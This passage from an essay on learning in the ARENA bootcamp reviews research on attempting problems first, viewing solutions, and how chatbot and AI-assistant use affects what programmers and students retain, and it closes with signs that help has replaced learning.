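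But expertise reversal depends on how much someone knows about the particular subject. An experienced web developer may be an expert at organising a program but a beginner at multiplying tensors, and one exercise can involve both. This may be why the app developer from ARBOx got more from a partner's demonstrations than from struggling alone, while Lang found some of the struggle worthwhile.

The age of ARENA's learners probably favours attempting first. The 2021 review found that trying problems first had no such advantage for children in the second and fifth grades, and worked better from secondary school onwards. Kapur and Roll suggest that older students may be better at judging their own solutions. ARENA's tests make part of this easier by showing learners when their code is wrong, though not always why.

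The delays in these studies are harder to compare with those in research work. Kapur tested students the next day, and Roediger and Karpicke waited at most a week. A research engineer may need to modify an attention layer months after the bootcamp, and by then the advantage of an early attempt could have grown or vanished.

Kapur gave both groups the same four periods, so the students who struggled first got no extra lessons. An ARENA participant who spends an hour stuck on one function may not have time for three others. The experiments therefore support a time-limited attempt much better than they support staying stuck for an hour.

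## When solutions and AI assistants are always within reach

A time-limited attempt only helps if the learner makes it. Learners can skip it by reading the provided solution, and now also by asking an AI assistant to write the missing function.

### What learners do with open answers

Tutoring software often gives a sequence of hints, the last of which tells the student exactly what to do. Some students click through the earlier hints too fast to have read them, then stop at the last one and follow it. LearnLab's *Clicking through hints* calls this a vivid type of help abuse.

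Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, thought that label was sometimes unfair, because a student who skips to the answer may be using it as a worked example and explaining to themselves why it is right. Their model used logged response times to separate good use of these final hints from bad, and it predicted learning. This suggests that what a learner does after opening ARENA's solution matters at least as much as the decision to open it. Someone who spends ten minutes working out why the mask comes before softmax is probably learning more than someone who clicks through two hints and moves on.

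The closest parallel to ARENA's open solutions is an introductory programming course at the University of Helsinki, where students could at first view the model solution to any assignment whenever they wanted. Many used the solutions sensibly, but a minority relied on them to get through the course and then did badly in the exam.

In a follow-up study, *Experimenting with Model Solutions as a Support Mechanism* (2019), Nygren, Leinonen and colleagues rationed the solutions. Students earned a coin for every 16 assignments they completed, and each coin bought one solution in advance, which they could submit as their own work for full credit. The 147 students in the analysis still spent only 37% of their coins on average, though some may have been saving them for an emergency.

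Students with less programming experience looked at solutions somewhat more often, and students mostly looked near deadlines. On the first week's deadline day, students viewed solutions for about 2% of the assignments they completed. This rose to about 30% on the last week's deadline day, when the assignments were bigger and harder. ARENA's interpretability week also has hard exercises and too little time, so even participants who intend to follow the norm will probably look more often then.

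Taking a hint instead may not always help. Nygren and colleagues cite a randomized experiment by Stephen-Martinez and Fox in which hints brought no benefit on a later test. They suggest that a student who sees only the next step may never grasp the whole process. A learner who reads only part of a solution runs the same risk.

Some learners can't use an answer even when they have it. *Usage of Hints on Coding-Based Summative Assessments* (2019) describes a coding exam in which students could reveal answers. Some students who revealed an answer still couldn't fit it into their code correctly.

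### Practising with a chatbot

A chatbot can give anything from a small hint to a finished answer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two chatbots in high-school mathematics. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 students in Turkey took part. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources, such as the textbook.

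*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, another version of the paper, reports that GPT Base improved performance during practice by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%, but that the GPT Base students did 17% worse than the control group once the researchers took the chatbots away. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that the GPT Tutor students showed no detectable deficit. Despite their huge improvement in practice, then, they ended up doing about as well as they would have with the textbook.

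Some of the harm may have come from bad answers. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students copied flawed answers from GPT Base without understanding the material. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but students could still copy its correct answers without understanding them.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among adults. In the second experiment, 585 people solved fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first eleven problems after a pretest, then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, they got 71% right, compared with 77% for people who had worked without it.

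Most people with the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they got 65% of the final problems right. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76%. The answer-seekers also skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for the hint-seekers. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people chose how to use the chatbot and nobody's pay depended on getting the problems right, so the answer-seekers may have cared less.

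### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people much more like ARENA's participants. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two exercises, which came with starter code and short explanations. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

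The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and didn't finish significantly faster. The researchers watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
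| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and stronger programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the two people with the highest average score got the code first and studied it afterwards, which counts somewhat against a strict rule of attempting exercises first. The people who kept asking for fixes were the slowest and did worst on the quiz, though they may have felt they were doing the exercise themselves.

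The programmers seem to have learned partly from their errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio pauses and resumes functions, which the quiz also tested, and the gap between the groups was widest on the debugging questions. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand did about as well as people who pasted it, so retyping ARENA's solution is unlikely to be a good substitute for attempting the exercise.

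Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could, which probably encouraged delegation, and quizzed them immediately afterwards. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, waited longer before testing. They had 55 computer science students, mostly beginners, write three functions in C with either ChatGPT or a web search.

| | ChatGPT | Web search |
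|---|---|---|
| Score on the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |

The students with ChatGPT submitted better code and remembered less about it. They didn't forget faster over the next two days, so they had apparently learned less to begin with. They had also worked for about a third less time, which may explain part of the difference.

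Barcaui's 2025 experiment with 120 people, which Fan summarises, had the longest delay between studying and testing. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

### Trials that found gains

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students who were allowed to use AI then scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test taken without it. A week later they were still ahead by 3.9 points, though this could be chance (p = 0.068).

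Some of the first gain may also reflect cheating, since more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules on that test. Excluding everyone who admitted it cuts the effect to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating doesn't explain the smaller gain a week later.

Two differences probably explain much of the conflict with the programming studies. Contractor and Reyes's students spent the same time on the task with or without AI, and those with AI moved some of it from writing to reading and searching. Bergh and Vassar's students just finished sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform, also links less time spent with less learning. Fan reports that after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily answer and did worse on supervised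 tests of what they retained, although their unsupervised scores went up.

The students also differed from ARENA learners in what they were trying to learn. A student can learn how gene editing works by reading about it and let a chatbot write up the result, whereas a learner doing an attention exercise is mainly there to practise writing the function.

How students used AI seems to matter too. Most of the AI users in Contractor and Reyes's study asked AI to explain things and worked alongside it. The 9% who only had it do the work submitted better essays at first, but lost that advantage a week later when they wrote without AI.

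For programming as a whole, generative AI has close to no effect on learning on average. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students and found an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from -0.18 to 0.47. The effect was 0.76 when students could use AI in the exam and -0.06 when they couldn't.

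Restricting the AI to advice may prevent harm without improving learning much. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes an experiment by Bassner and colleagues in which programming students used an AI tutor that withheld solutions, a general chatbot or no AI. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercises and were less frustrated than the group without AI, but neither learned more.

A more promising use is to have the AI comment on an attempt the learner has already made. In a trial with 968 people that Fan describes, participants practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and improved by 0.98 standard deviations. Empathic communication is a very different skill from writing PyTorch code, but an ARENA learner could use AI in a similar way by finishing a function and then asking for criticism of it.

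### ARENA's position, and the case for delegating dull code

ARENA has moved away from its old advice against Copilot but doesn't appear to have a formal policy on AI tools in its exercises, so learners have to decide for themselves which work to give to AI.

A commenter under Lang's guide suggests starting with logging and plotting. They would highlight the training loop in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, ask it to add the logging, and then look over the result. This goes a step further than Lang's advice to read the solution.

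Shen and Tamkin's last pilot gives the commenter some support. Only 60% of the programmers without AI finished both exercises in time, and several got stuck on ordinary Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio, so the researchers gave everyone syntax hints in the main study. Time spent struggling with a plotting library is similarly wasted if the exercise is meant to teach attention.

The same study suggests that people learn little about whatever they delegate. Someone who always has an AI write the logging code probably won't learn to write it, which is fine if an AI will always be available. But they still need to notice when the result is wrong. For example, if the code records the loss (the model's error) on only the last batch of data and the learner thinks it is an average, the chart will look plausible but be misleading.

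Learners also can't always tell which code is dull. The dimensionality calculation that McDougall made into its own exercise was originally inside a plotting function. A learner who left all the plotting to an AI assistant would have skipped implementing one of the main ideas.

The bigger risk is that learners will delegate more and more. Four of Shen and Tamkin's programmers began by asking the assistant a question or two and ended up having it write everything. The commenter's rule is sensible, but it is still a guess, because none of these trials tested people who delegated only the dull parts. It will work best for learners who decide what to delegate before they get stuck.

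### Signs that help has replaced learning

Passing the tests is a poor sign of learning when an assistant wrote the code, and learners' own sense of what they learned is not much better. Some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers admitted they had been "lazy" and still had gaps, but PsyPost reports a mismatch between what Bastani's students thought they had learned and how they performed.

A test taken without help is more informative, and may change how people study. In *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati followed 68 undergraduates who could use AI freely for homework but not in three midterm exams. AI users did worse than non-users on the first exam, but the gap shrank over the term. The researchers think many students saw how using AI had affected their results and adjusted. ARENA's learners have to set such tests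 for themselves.

These signs are rough, but each is quick to check:

- **The learner can't rewrite the function from a blank page.** It's best to try this a day or two later. The new version doesn't have to match the old one word for word, but it should pass the tests. Two days after Bergh and Vassar's experiment, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others.
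- **The learner can't predict what a changed line will do.** Suppose the attention scores form a grid, with a row for each position that is reading and a column for each position it can read from. Softmax should make each row add up to 1. A learner who understands the code can say, before running it, that applying softmax in the other direction will make each column add up to 1 instead.
- **Every error message goes straight to the assistant.** A learner should be able to offer at least one guess about the cause first.
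- **The learner gives up sooner than before.** If the solution was a last resort on Monday and is open within a minute by Thursday, the exercises may have got harder, but the learner may also have stopped trying.
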